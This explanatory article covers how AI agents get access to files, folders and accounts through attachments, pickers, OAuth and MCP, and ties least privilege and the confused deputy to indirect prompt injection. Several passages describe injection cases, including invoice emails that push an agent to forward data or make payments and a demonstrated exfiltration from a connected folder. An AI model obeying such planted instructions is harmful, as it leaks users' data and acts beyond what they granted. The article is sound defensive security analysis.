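# How AI agents get access to data, and the security risks of using tools on shared content

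## What it means for an agent to have access to data

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with a program carrying out the actions the model specifies. People use agents to answer email, edit documents, search company records, write software and operate web browsers. An agent can get the data it needs in two broad ways. A user can give it a particular item, for instance by attaching a file to a message, or the agent can already have access to an account, a disk or a browser and open whatever the task seems to require.

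How an agent gets data affects security because much of what it reads comes from people other than its user. Anyone can send a message to a mailbox, and several people may write in a shared document. An outsider can put instructions in such content, hoping the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. If it works, the harm depends largely on what the agent could already read, change or send.

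### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces output such as text. It cannot open a file or send a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent gets around this. A developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. The model writes a structured request for one of them, a tool call, and ordinary code carries the request out. That code usually runs on the developer's side, though Anthropic's own servers run some tools, web search among them. The cycle goes as follows:

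1. The program sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each call and collects the output.
4. The program sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool outputs.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, normally because it has written a final answer.

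A model's context is all the text and images it receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how the context grows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex appends the output of every tool call to the prompt and queries the model again, and a single turn of conversation can include hundreds of calls. When the user sends another message, the prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. Once the prompt exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. A document that the agent opened at the start can therefore still affect a much later tool call, either directly or through what the shorter list kept of it.

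The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight the item should have. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A role can affect how the model treats a passage, but the passage can still influence the output whatever its role.

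An agent's access to data sits outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the component that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. An agent "has access" to a mailbox when the program around the model can present a credential that the mail service accepts, and will do so when the model writes the right tool call.

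### One invoice, two kinds of access

Suppose a user wants an agent to check whether the sums on a supplier's invoice add up and whether the price matches the one agreed. The user can attach the invoice to the conversation as a PDF, or connect their whole mailbox and ask the agent to check the latest invoice from that supplier. With the mailbox connected, the agent searches it, opens a message and reads the attached invoice. Both methods may well produce the same answer, but attaching the PDF gives the agent one document, while connecting the mailbox lets it read years of correspondence and, if the connection allows it, send mail in the user's name.

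Three questions separate the two cases.

- **Who picks the item?** The user picks the attached PDF. In the mailbox, the agent picks the message, through the search terms that the model writes into a tool call.
- **When?** The user picks the PDF before the agent starts. The agent picks a message in the middle of the loop, when its context may already hold text from other messages.
- **How long does the access last?** The attachment serves one task or one conversation. The mailbox stays open to the agent until someone disconnects it.

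User-granted access is access to particular items that a user gives the agent for the current task. Ambient access is access the agent already has whenever it runs, without the user naming the item it will use. The term comes from "ambient authority" in computer security, which means permission a program can use just because it runs under a certain account, without specifying which permission it is relying on.

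These are the ends of a scale, and many common arrangements fall somewhere between them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the item | When | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice attached as a PDF | User | Before the task | The task or conversation |
| Folder of invoices that the user chose | User picks the folder, agent picks the file | Folder before the task, file during it | Until the session ends or the user withdraws the folder |
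| Mailbox connected for one task | Agent | During the task | Until the task ends |
| Mailbox connected once by consent | Agent | During any later task | Until someone revokes the connection |
| Whole computer or logged-in browser | Agent | During any task | Whenever the agent runs |

The last column covers only future reads. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, note that revoking access to a source can block later reads, but that information the agent has already stored needs separate controls, and that nobody can recall information that has already reached a recipient.

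A mailbox that the user connected once works as ambient access from the second task onward. It is easy to misplace on the scale because the user deliberately consented to the connection, perhaps with the invoice in mind. When the same user asks the agent to plan a trip a month later, the agent can still read the mailbox, even though the user hasn't mentioned it or any message in it for the new task.

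Surapani and colleagues classify delegation along two axes. Delegation is explicit if it produces a concrete record, such as a token or a policy decision, and implicit if the system infers it from an instruction. It is scoped if it limits such things as resources, operations, time and purpose. Unscoped delegation grants ambient authority, which the agent can reuse across tasks. Connecting a mailbox by consent is explicit delegation because it creates a token, but it does little to limit the agent to any one task. They observe that a typical permission to read files does not record the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or when the task ends.

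### Hardy's compiler

Programs with more access than their task requires caused trouble long before language models. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy. He tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which programming language features people used and write them to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory.

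Tymshare's billing information was also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had its license and allowed the request. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

No single line of the compiler was at fault. Hardy's account is that the code which wrote the debugging output was correct when somebody wrote it, and became wrong on the day that staff added the license. He goes through the obvious repairs, all of which involve checking the file name, and finds something wrong with each:

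- The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output to another directory.
- It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there.
- It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to keep changing the compiler as staff added more.

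Adding conditions to the operating system's rules for opening files did not help much either. Each new condition that let programs open some class of files made previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. When Hardy last wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were the license and the customer, who passed on their own authority by running the compiler. (In a 2026 mailing-list discussion among capability researchers, which Mark Miller began under the title *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, William Leslie takes this to mean that, as on Unix, a program has access to the things of the person who runs it.) The compiler should have used the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify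 which one a request relied on. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could open the file at all. Hardy named the problem after the "confused deputy", a program that someone leads to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the same idea a formal definition. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

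1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user does not have the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy does.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

In Hardy's story, o is the billing file and r is the right to write to it. The definition does not require malice or a bug in D.

Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and programs also held authority over things other than files.

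Hardy came to favour a solution called the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, *Confused Deputy*, give the familiar example of a file descriptor, the handle that an operating system returns when a program opens a file. The program then reads or writes through the handle without needing the file's name again.

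With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each customer would pass it another for the debugging output's destination. The compiler would not need file names. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, so the attack would fail even if nobody had foreseen it, which checks on file names could not ensure.

Hardy had a stake in this conclusion, since he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists and performed very well, but he gives no figures. The argument about naming and authority does not depend on those reports, and others have generalised it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a blog summary of a 2003 paper by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, describes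 confused deputy problems as inherent in systems with ambient authority.

### Least privilege

Tymshare's compiler needed to write one file in SYSX but received permission to write all of them. This broke the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder had already published as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. It holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They write that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, so there are fewer programs to examine after a misuse. They compare the principle to the military practice of "need-to-know".

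The principle is slightly older than the 1975 paper that made it famous. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), an internal memo about the Multics operating system, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The memo also states the principle more strongly, saying that designers should make even potential unnecessary connections between parts of a system impossible. On that view, giving an agent a mailbox connection its task doesn't need is a design flaw, even if the agent has never misused it. Saltzer found that most violations in Multics came from short-term programming convenience, or from cases where no other goal offered guidance.

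Least privilege would have partly protected Tymshare. A license that covered only the statistics file would have saved the billing information, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output and overwritten the statistics. Hardy says any fix must protect that file as well. Alan Karp, another participant in the 2026 mailing-list discussion, says that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with the confused deputy. He defines a confused deputy as a program that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else", and a program with very few permissions can still do that. Karp is right about the cause, but least privilege does reduce the possible loss, which also matters to a person deciding what to connect to an agent.

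The rule is harder to apply to agents, because the privileges that a job "requires" depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a problem of choosing a plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions, A(π), all fall within G, the set it currently has under a valid grant (A(π) ⊆ G), and it should prefer plans that expose less. In the invoice example, the task needs only one PDF, but a plan to search the mailbox requires permission to read the mailbox, so someone auditing the plan alone would find nothing excessive.

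Surapani and colleagues add that much of an agent's value lies in its flexibility, which tempts developers to provide a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. They distinguish several levels at which a developer can apply the principle. For the invoice these come to:

- which tools the agent can see at all;
- whether the current step needs the tool that the model has chosen;
- which message or recipient the tool call may name;
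- how much of a message the tool returns to the model;
- what a second agent receives if the first one passes on part of the work.

### From the compiler to the agent

The invoice example is fairly close to Hardy's story. The agent corresponds to the compiler, and the mailbox connection corresponds to the home files license. Attaching the PDF is like handing over a capability, since the user chooses the document and gives access to it in the same act. Asking the agent to check "the latest invoice from the supplier" is like typing a file name, because the words indicate an item but the right to open it comes separately, from the mailbox connection.

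Surapani and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting another action, such as forwarding data or making a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment or mail service receives a valid credential and carries out the request. It can confirm which program is calling, but it cannot detect that the request originated in text written by a stranger.

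The literature uses "confused deputy" for two situations that differ in who lacks authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as a case where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user giving the command is not. In its example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent answers because it can read the personnel database, which the employee has no right to do. With a personal mailbox, the user has every right to the contents, and the person without authority is whoever wrote the message. The four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* also fit this second situation if U stands for the sender and sending a message that the agent later reads counts as sending the agent a request.

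The comparison is weak in one respect, because text in a message can change an agent's task itself, including which tool it calls, with what inputs, and whether it acts at all. The customer at Tymshare controlled only the name of a file, and the compiler still compiled and wrote its debugging output, but to the wrong place. Surapani and colleagues list three differences from the operating-system case: an agent's choices depend on its prompt and are probabilistic; the authority is spread over users, operators, agents and services; and the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's compiler received it as an explicit instruction from the person running it.

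Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model is "inherently confusable", because it predicts the next token from everything before it and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He expects that developers may never remove the weakness completely, and advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. So fixes that worked for the compiler, including capabilities, may not work as well for an agent.

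### Permission, authority, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms for what an agent may do. People use these terms loosely, but the differences between them matter when something goes wrong.

A **permission** is a single rule that allows a specific operation, such as reading messages in one mailbox.

**Authority** is everything a program can read or change through all the permissions it holds. It can be broader than any one setting suggests. Codex, for example, has a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin explains that it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by other services. These tools have to enforce their own limits, so the agent's authority depends on what all of its tools can do together.

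A **grant** is the part of their authority that a user delegates to the agent for a task, under stated conditions and within any organisational rules. A user who says "Read this invoice and tell me whether the total is right" gives a narrow grant, even if the agent's authority covers the whole mailbox.

An **approval** is an explicit yes from the user or from a reviewer the organisation has appointed. It either permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant.

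Ideally an agent's authority would match what the user granted, but software often loses the conditions along the way. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly as a policy, but then issues a credential that authorizes sending mail without limiting the content or the recipient. The mail service would accept this credential for a message to Bob too, and every component would have followed its own rules. Zhou and Zhang write the missing requirement as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, where P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the terms of the policy, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. A message to Bob falls outside ⟦P⟧, so the implementation doesn't meet the requirement.

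The same distinction helps determine what a document may properly contribute to a task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory can establish which address belongs to Alice, because the user has already allowed a message to her and only the address is missing. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a new recipient, which the grant does not cover. Likewise, the invoice can supply the amount due and the date, which the agent needs. If the invoice also contains a request to send a copy of the supplier correspondence to another address, the agent has that request in its context, but the user has still granted nothing beyond the check.

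## Access to what the user hands over: attached files, file pickers and chosen folders

Users can give an agent access to data by attaching a file such as an invoice to a conversation, picking a file from cloud storage, or choosing one folder for the agent to work in. In each case the user's choice limits what the agent can read, which makes these the simplest ways to keep access close to what the task needs. But the limit is weaker than it looks, because the software may keep the file after the task ends, the file may contain text from a stranger, and the agent may have other access while it reads.

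### What happens to an attached file

Attaching a file puts a copy on the servers of the company that runs the assistant. In ChatGPT and Claude, the file then goes through roughly these steps:

1. The user picks the file in a file dialog or drags it into the chat, and the app uploads a copy.
2. The company stores the copy with the conversation, and sometimes in a separate file library as well.
3. Software extracts the text and, for some formats, turns the pages into images. With a data file, the model may instead write code that opens the file in a sandbox.
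4. The text, the images or the output of the code enter the model's context together with the user's question.
5. The copy stays until the user deletes it or a retention period runs out.

ChatGPT accepts files of up to 512 MB and caps text documents at 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. Claude accepts up to 20 files per chat, each up to 500 MB, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*.

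The third step determines what the model receives. Anthropic says its system converts each page of a PDF into an image and provides it with the page's extracted text, so Claude can use charts as well as words. Claude gets only the text from other document formats. ChatGPT also reads the images in a PDF that a user attaches directly, but OpenAI warns that it may miss them if the user saved the same PDF as a project file. If the total on an invoice is part of a scanned image, ChatGPT's answer could depend on where the user put the file.

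Agents often process spreadsheets by running code in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes a notebook in which ChatGPT writes and runs Python code on the uploaded data. The model then receives the code's output, which may contain only a small part of the file. The notebook cannot make web requests or call outside services, so code running there cannot directly send the spreadsheet to anyone.

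How long the copy lasts depends on where it is stored. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

| Where the copy is | How long it normally stays |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days |
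| ChatGPT file library | Until the user deletes the file itself, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT project | Until someone deletes the file or the project, then up to 30 days |
| Claude chat on a consumer plan | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Request through Anthropic's developer interface | Up to 30 days, or longer if the developer uses its file storage service |

Both companies make exceptions for security and legal obligations. Anthropic may also keep de-identified data for up to five years if a consumer allows training on it, and it keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as violating its usage policy. Other companies set a fixed expiry date. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, keeps attached files for 30 days, or 7 days for Enterprise Pro users, according to its help page *Security and privacy with file uploads*.

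According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically saves eligible uploads to a library, and they stay there even if the user deletes the chat. Deleting the saved copy may still leave some of its content in the chat, so a user who wants to remove a file has to delete both.

### Why picking a file can be the permission

A web page normally cannot read the files on a visitor's disk. A page that needs a file can include a file input, the "choose file" button. The browser opens a dialog, the user picks a file, and the page can read only that file. O'Callahan (2011), in *Permissions For Web Applications*, remarks that the file input "accidentally invented" an excellent permission model. The user has to choose the file anyway, and choosing it gives the page permission to read it.

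He compares this with two alternatives. One is a warning that interrupts the user to ask for approval, which people soon learn to accept without reading. The other is the list of permissions that Android phones then displayed before an app first ran. A user who had never opened the app couldn't tell why it needed them, and refusing meant doing without the app. A file dialog avoids both problems because the request comes when its purpose is obvious. A reader commented on the post that permission to read one file shouldn't let an app scan the whole drive, and O'Callahan replied that no app should ever be allowed to do that. Macs now have a setting called Full Disk Access that lets users give an app nearly that much access.

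A picked file works like one of Hardy's capabilities. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) cites two experimental desktop systems built on this idea, CapDesk and Polaris, which gave applications very few privileges and let users grant them access to individual files through a trusted dialog called a powerbox. Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8 later adopted the approach for picking files.

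This only works if the browser or the operating system controls the dialog, because an app that could draw the dialog or click in it could grant itself any access. Even a person's click is weak evidence of consent. O'Callahan opposed granting permissions on a click alone because a page can easily get people to click on it.

### Access control gadgets

Roesner and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research extended the file picker's logic to cameras, location, the clipboard, contacts and other things that belong to the user. They wanted users to grant permissions in the course of using an app, without interruptions, and they wanted those permissions to cover no more than the task needed.

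Their solution was the access control gadget, a button or other control that appears inside an app but belongs to the system. Each kind of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program through which all access to it must pass. Taking a photo works as follows:

1. The app asks the operating system to place a camera gadget at a certain spot in its window.
2. The camera's resource monitor supplies the gadget, and the app cannot alter how it looks.
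3. The user clicks the gadget, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, informs the monitor which app it was in.
4. The monitor takes one photo and has the kernel pass it to the app.

The app never controls the camera, so it can't keep the permission and take the photo later, when the camera is pointing at something else. For longer uses such as navigation, the monitor records a permission for the session, which ends when the user stops it or closes the app. The design also allows scheduled and permanent access, but these are harder to limit to what the app needs because neither coincides with a user action.

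Files work the same way. A "choose content" gadget opens a window in which each storage service displays its own listing. When the user picks an item, the kernel moves it from the service to the app. The program that runs the picker never gets access to the item itself. The researchers built a working version for Dropbox.

All of this requires a trusted path between the user and the gadget, meaning that the user sees the real gadget and the system receives the user's real input. The kernel enforces several rules to provide it:

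- An app cannot change a gadget's pixels.
- A gadget works only while it is opaque and completely visible. If anything covers part of it, the kernel turns it grey and inactive.
- A gadget becomes active only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. Otherwise an app could make one appear under the cursor just as the user was about to click.
- Only input from physical devices counts, and it goes only to the app in use, so no app can fake a click in another one. The kernel also draws the cursor over a gadget.
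- By default only the outermost app can contain gadgets, which stops an advertisement from passing off its own request as one from the page around it.

A counterfeit gadget matters much less, because clicking it grants no access. A malicious app could still trick users into clicking real gadgets. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location gadgets as its circles.

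They also tested whether a weaker trusted path would be enough. In an earlier design, apps drew their own copy and paste buttons, and the system controlled only the cursor, which displayed text stating the button's true function. Some of the buttons had misleading labels in an online study with 139 participants. Most participants (61%) reported not noticing the cursor text, and only 44% of those who noticed it reported seeing that it sometimes contradicted the button. The attacks succeeded in 87% of trials, even though the cursor text was correct. Mentioning the cursor text in the instructions made no significant difference.

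AI agents complicate the rule about physical input because some can operate the screen directly. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* notes that when Claude does this in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, it clicks and types without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. The 2012 design would ignore clicks generated by software, but ordinary desktops let authorised programs generate them. When an agent is operating the computer, a click in a file dialog therefore no longer proves that the user picked the file.

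### What users expected and what apps needed

The same 139 people answered questions about the clipboard, which any app could read at the time. The largest group, more than 40%, wrongly believed that apps could read it only when the user pasted.

In a second online survey, Roesner and colleagues showed 186 participants screenshots of real Android apps. They asked when participants thought an app could use the camera, the phone's location or text messaging, and when it should be able to. For the camera and text messages, most people believed the app had no access until they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should work that way. They worried less about location. Most thought an app could get their location without a button press, although most still wanted it to require one.

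Two further scenarios concerned lasting access. One app displayed a reminder whenever the user reached a certain place; 69% recognised that it needed permanent access to location, and 59% thought it should have that access. The other app sent a text message after a missed call; 62% wrongly believed that it could send texts only then, and 74% thought it should be limited in this way.

Many people therefore assumed that a permission covered only the purpose they had granted it for, which was generally untrue on their phones. Someone who connects a mailbox to an agent to check one invoice might assume the same. The surveys are modest evidence for this, since they covered phone apps, date from about 2012, and had mostly male respondents (111 of 139 and 154 of 186).

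The researchers also examined how much access 100 popular Android apps needed. They found 143 cases of access to user-owned resources. In 62% of these, the access followed directly from something the user did, so permission for a single use or session would have been enough. They concluded that only five of the apps needed permanent access.

The share would probably be higher for agents. A photo app needs the camera when someone takes a photo. But a user who asks an agent to find every invoice that mentions a discount can't pick the files in advance, because finding them is the agent's task. Picking works best when the user already knows which item the agent needs.

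### One file, one folder or the whole drive

Apps can request narrow or broad access to a user's Google Drive. According to Google, the drive.file scope limits an app to files that the user picks for it or that it creates, though the app can change and delete those files as well as read them. The drive scope covers all the user's files, and drive.readonly lets an app see and download all of them. Google classes the last two as restricted.

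The narrow scope works together with the Google Picker, which Google likens to the "File Open" dialog on a computer. For a desktop or mobile app, the Google documentation describes this sequence:

1. The app opens a Google page in the user's normal browser and requests drive.file.
2. The user signs in, consents, and browses their Drive in the Picker.
3. The user picks one or more files, and Google returns their IDs to the app along with a code.
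4. The app exchanges the code for an OAuth token, a credential for using the account without its password, and uses the token and the IDs to fetch the files.

The user browses on Google's page, and the app receives the IDs of the picked files. During this process, the app may request only the drive.file scope. In a forum post, *How to limit the scope to access Google Drive*, a developer reported that a script using this narrow scope got a "File not found" error when it tried to change files it had not created.

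The grant is still wider than permission to read one file once. It lets the app edit and delete the picked file, even if the task only involves reading it. The app can also obtain a new token later and use it on files the user picked earlier. And the user may only be approving the app's choice of file. Google (2024) announced a way for apps to open the Picker with particular files already in view, which saves searching when, for instance, someone has pasted a link to a document.

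Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request a restricted Drive scope if their users only upload, download or delete specific files. An agent that searches someone's whole Drive does more than that, so its developer has a better argument for requesting such a broad scope.

Sharing a folder gives an agent more access than attaching a file, but less than sharing a whole drive. In Cowork, the user connects folders on their computer, and Claude can read and write files only in those folders, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Claude does the work on Anthropic's servers and reaches the folders through a desktop app, which has to be open. Any local file it opens therefore leaves the computer for processing. Anthropic also says that a folder attached to a project is available in every new session of that project.

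| Grant | What the agent can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice attached to a chat | The uploaded copy | Nothing in the original |
| Invoice picked under drive.file | Picked files and files the app created | The same files, including deleting them |
| Folder connected to Cowork | Everything in the folder, including files that arrive later | The same files, though permanent deletion needs the user's approval |
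| Google's full drive scope | Every file in the user's Drive | Every file, including deleting it |

When a user gives an agent access to a folder or a full drive, the agent decides which files to open. A folder is much safer if it holds little, so Anthropic suggests creating a dedicated working folder for Claude. It also suggests keeping backups of important files.

### Where the user's choice stops helping

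By picking a file, the user indicates that they want the agent to read it, but they may not know whether the contents are safe. Users often hand over a document because they haven't read it yet.

Roesner and colleagues sorted threats into three kinds, "when" (an app uses a resource at a moment the user didn't intend), "who" (the wrong app gets access) and "what" (an app receives content other than what the user specified). The unwanted content may be private data the user never meant to share, or malicious material made to exploit the app that receives it. Their design addresses the first two kinds. They explicitly left the third out of scope and described protection against malicious content as a separate research problem.

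They reviewed known browser vulnerabilities that involved access to users' resources and judged that their design would eliminate 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. But among vulnerabilities involving dangerous content that a user moved from one application to another, it would have stopped none of the six in Chrome and one of the two in Firefox. Those attacks also required a flaw in the receiving application. An attack on an agent can work with ordinary sentences alone, because the model may follow them as instructions. Researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated a set of attacks against ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, one variant of which arrived in a file that the user uploaded.

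A document that the user picks for one question can also affect later conversations in which they never mention it. ChatGPT may save the invoice to the library, and OpenAI describes a setting that lets ChatGPT refer to library files automatically. If the Memory feature is on, ChatGPT may also use files and chats to remember details about the user between conversations. Projects reuse material more openly. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that they keep files, chats and instructions together so that ChatGPT can use the same context for continuing work. In Cowork's cloud sessions, what comes up in a task can carry over into ordinary chats, though Anthropic lets users turn memory off before a task starts. If a document contains hostile instructions, the agent may therefore follow them in a later conversation even if it didn't the first time.

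A more ordinary problem with folders is that people forget what is in them. Anthropic gives organising the Downloads folder as an example task for Cowork. For many people, that folder holds bank statements and scans of identity documents alongside files from strangers, so giving an agent access to it both exposes private data and lets in outside text. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a security notice for staff, warns that people might connect a folder containing student records or credentials without fully understanding how much access they are giving.

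The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that could send out files from a folder connected to Anthropic's Cowork, which in the demonstration held confidential real estate documents. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive local files away from Cowork while encouraging them to have it organise their desktops. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic places much of the responsibility on users, who decide which folders and connected accounts Claude can see. That is reasonable for a new folder with three invoices in it, but a lot to ask of someone with ten years of downloads.

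Choosing a single file protects the user least when the agent already has broad access. Roesner and colleagues assumed that each application starts with no access to the user's resources, so it could reach only what the user picked. An agent may already have access to a mailbox, a calendar and a browser when the user attaches an invoice, and text in the invoice could direct the agent to use them. ChatGPT's notebook cannot reach the internet, but that restriction applies only to the code in the notebook, not to a mail connection in the same conversation. Anthropic makes the same point about Cowork, where isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude can read or do through the access it has.

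According to Anthropic, an injection can succeed only if the agent both reads content from outside the user's trusted sources and can take actions that could harm the user. An attached invoice from a supplier meets the first condition. If the agent has no other data and no way to send anything, hostile text in the invoice might still make it report a false total, but couldn't make it leak the user's data. If the user's mailbox is connected, the same invoice puts years of correspondence at risk. Attaching a single file therefore limits the risk only if the user also switches off the mailbox for that conversation, which in Claude they can do from the same menu they use to attach the file.

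## Standing access to online accounts

Assistants reach outside accounts such as mail, calendars, cloud storage and code repositories through connectors. Most connectors rely on OAuth, the standard that apps also use to fetch files picked from Google Drive. A user typically sets up a connector once and may never look at its settings again. Switching off a mailbox for one conversation doesn't remove the connection, which is still available in the next conversation.

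### Connecting a mailbox, step by step

Google publishes instructions for connecting Gmail to Claude and other agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Together with the usual OAuth procedure, they give this sequence:

1. Whoever sets up the connection registers the agent with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the program in later requests. They also list the scopes it will ask for. A scope is a named set of operations and data. For Gmail, Google lists two, gmail.readonly and gmail.compose.
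2. The user clicks a button to connect Gmail, and the agent's app opens a Google page in the browser. The user signs in there, so the app never receives the password.
3. Google displays a consent screen with the app's name and the access it wants, and the user agrees.
4. Google sends the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token. This token works for about an hour.
5. If the app asked for offline access, Google also issues a refresh token. The app can use it to obtain new access tokens when the user is not there.
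6. The app fetches a list of tools from Google's Gmail server and passes it to the model. One tool searches mail threads, another retrieves a thread, and another creates a draft.
7. The user asks what Ariel said in her last email about the marketing plan. The model writes a call to the search tool, then a call to retrieve the latest thread. The app sends both calls with the access token, and the text of the thread enters the model's context.
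8. Eventually the user or an administrator revokes the connection, and Google stops accepting the tokens.

The consent in step 3 covers an app and a set of scopes, but not a particular task. The access token alone works for anything the user asks in the next hour. From step 5 on, the app can renew its own access until someone revokes it, so a single consent gives it access for every later task.

Google issues a refresh token only if the app's request includes a specific setting. Without this token, the user has to sign in again about every hour. Google's troubleshooting advice explains how to stop these prompts, which would annoy anyone who uses the connection daily. But the prompts are also the only regular reminder in the sequence that the agent still has access to the mailbox.

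### What the scopes cover

Neither Gmail scope can limit an agent to one sender, one month or one invoice. The scopes Google lists for its other services are similarly broad.

| Service | What the agent can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Every message | Drafts; it can also send mail |
| Drive | Every file | Files that the app created or the user picked for it |
| Docs | Every document | Every document |
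| Calendar | Calendars and events | Nothing |
| Chat | Conversations, their members and messages | It can post messages and change some of the user's settings |

Google's list of scopes for Drive includes both the narrow drive.file scope and drive.readonly, which lets the agent read all the user's files. When both are granted, drive.file limits only what the agent can change. However, Google runs a separate server for each product, so a user can connect Gmail without connecting Drive.

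An agent's access token can permit more than its tools do. In one of Google's examples, the agent creates a draft, which the user then reviews and sends from Gmail, but the gmail.compose scope also allows sending. Removing a sending tool keeps the model from requesting that a message be sent, but other software could still send one using the same token. The worst that could happen to an account therefore depends on the token's scopes, not on the tools the assistant displays.

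On the same page, Google warns users about indirect prompt injection and advises them not to ask an agent to process emails or documents from unverified sources. Users can follow that advice when they pick the file themselves, but it is much harder with a mailbox, where anyone can send a message and the agent chooses which messages to open.

In companies, an administrator may decide whether to connect an employee's account. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a feature that lets administrators control connectors' access from one place, which makes it easier to withdraw a connection from everyone at once. But an administrator who decides for a whole company knows even less than the individual user about which tasks will need the mailbox.

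### What MCP settles and what it leaves open

With MCP, developers do not have to write a separate integration for every pair of assistant and service. The June 2025 version of the MCP specification also includes optional authorisation rules, which apply OAuth to servers that agents reach over the web. A server sends the agent's app the address where it can get a token, and the app requests one for that particular server. The server must refuse tokens issued for a different service, and it must not pass the token it receives on to another service. Without these two restrictions, a server could become a confused deputy, using a token outside the connection it was meant for. The OAuth rules do not cover tools that run on the user's computer, which usually take their credentials from that computer's settings.

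The service still decides what its scopes cover, how long a token lasts and which operations need the user's confirmation. In the Gmail example, Google chose the hourly expiry and the setting for refresh tokens. Another service could follow every MCP rule and offer a single scope for the entire account. The rules also provide no way to tell whether a call fits the task the user had in mind. If the token is valid and its scope includes reading mail, a request to open an old message from a doctor looks just like a request to open the supplier's invoice.

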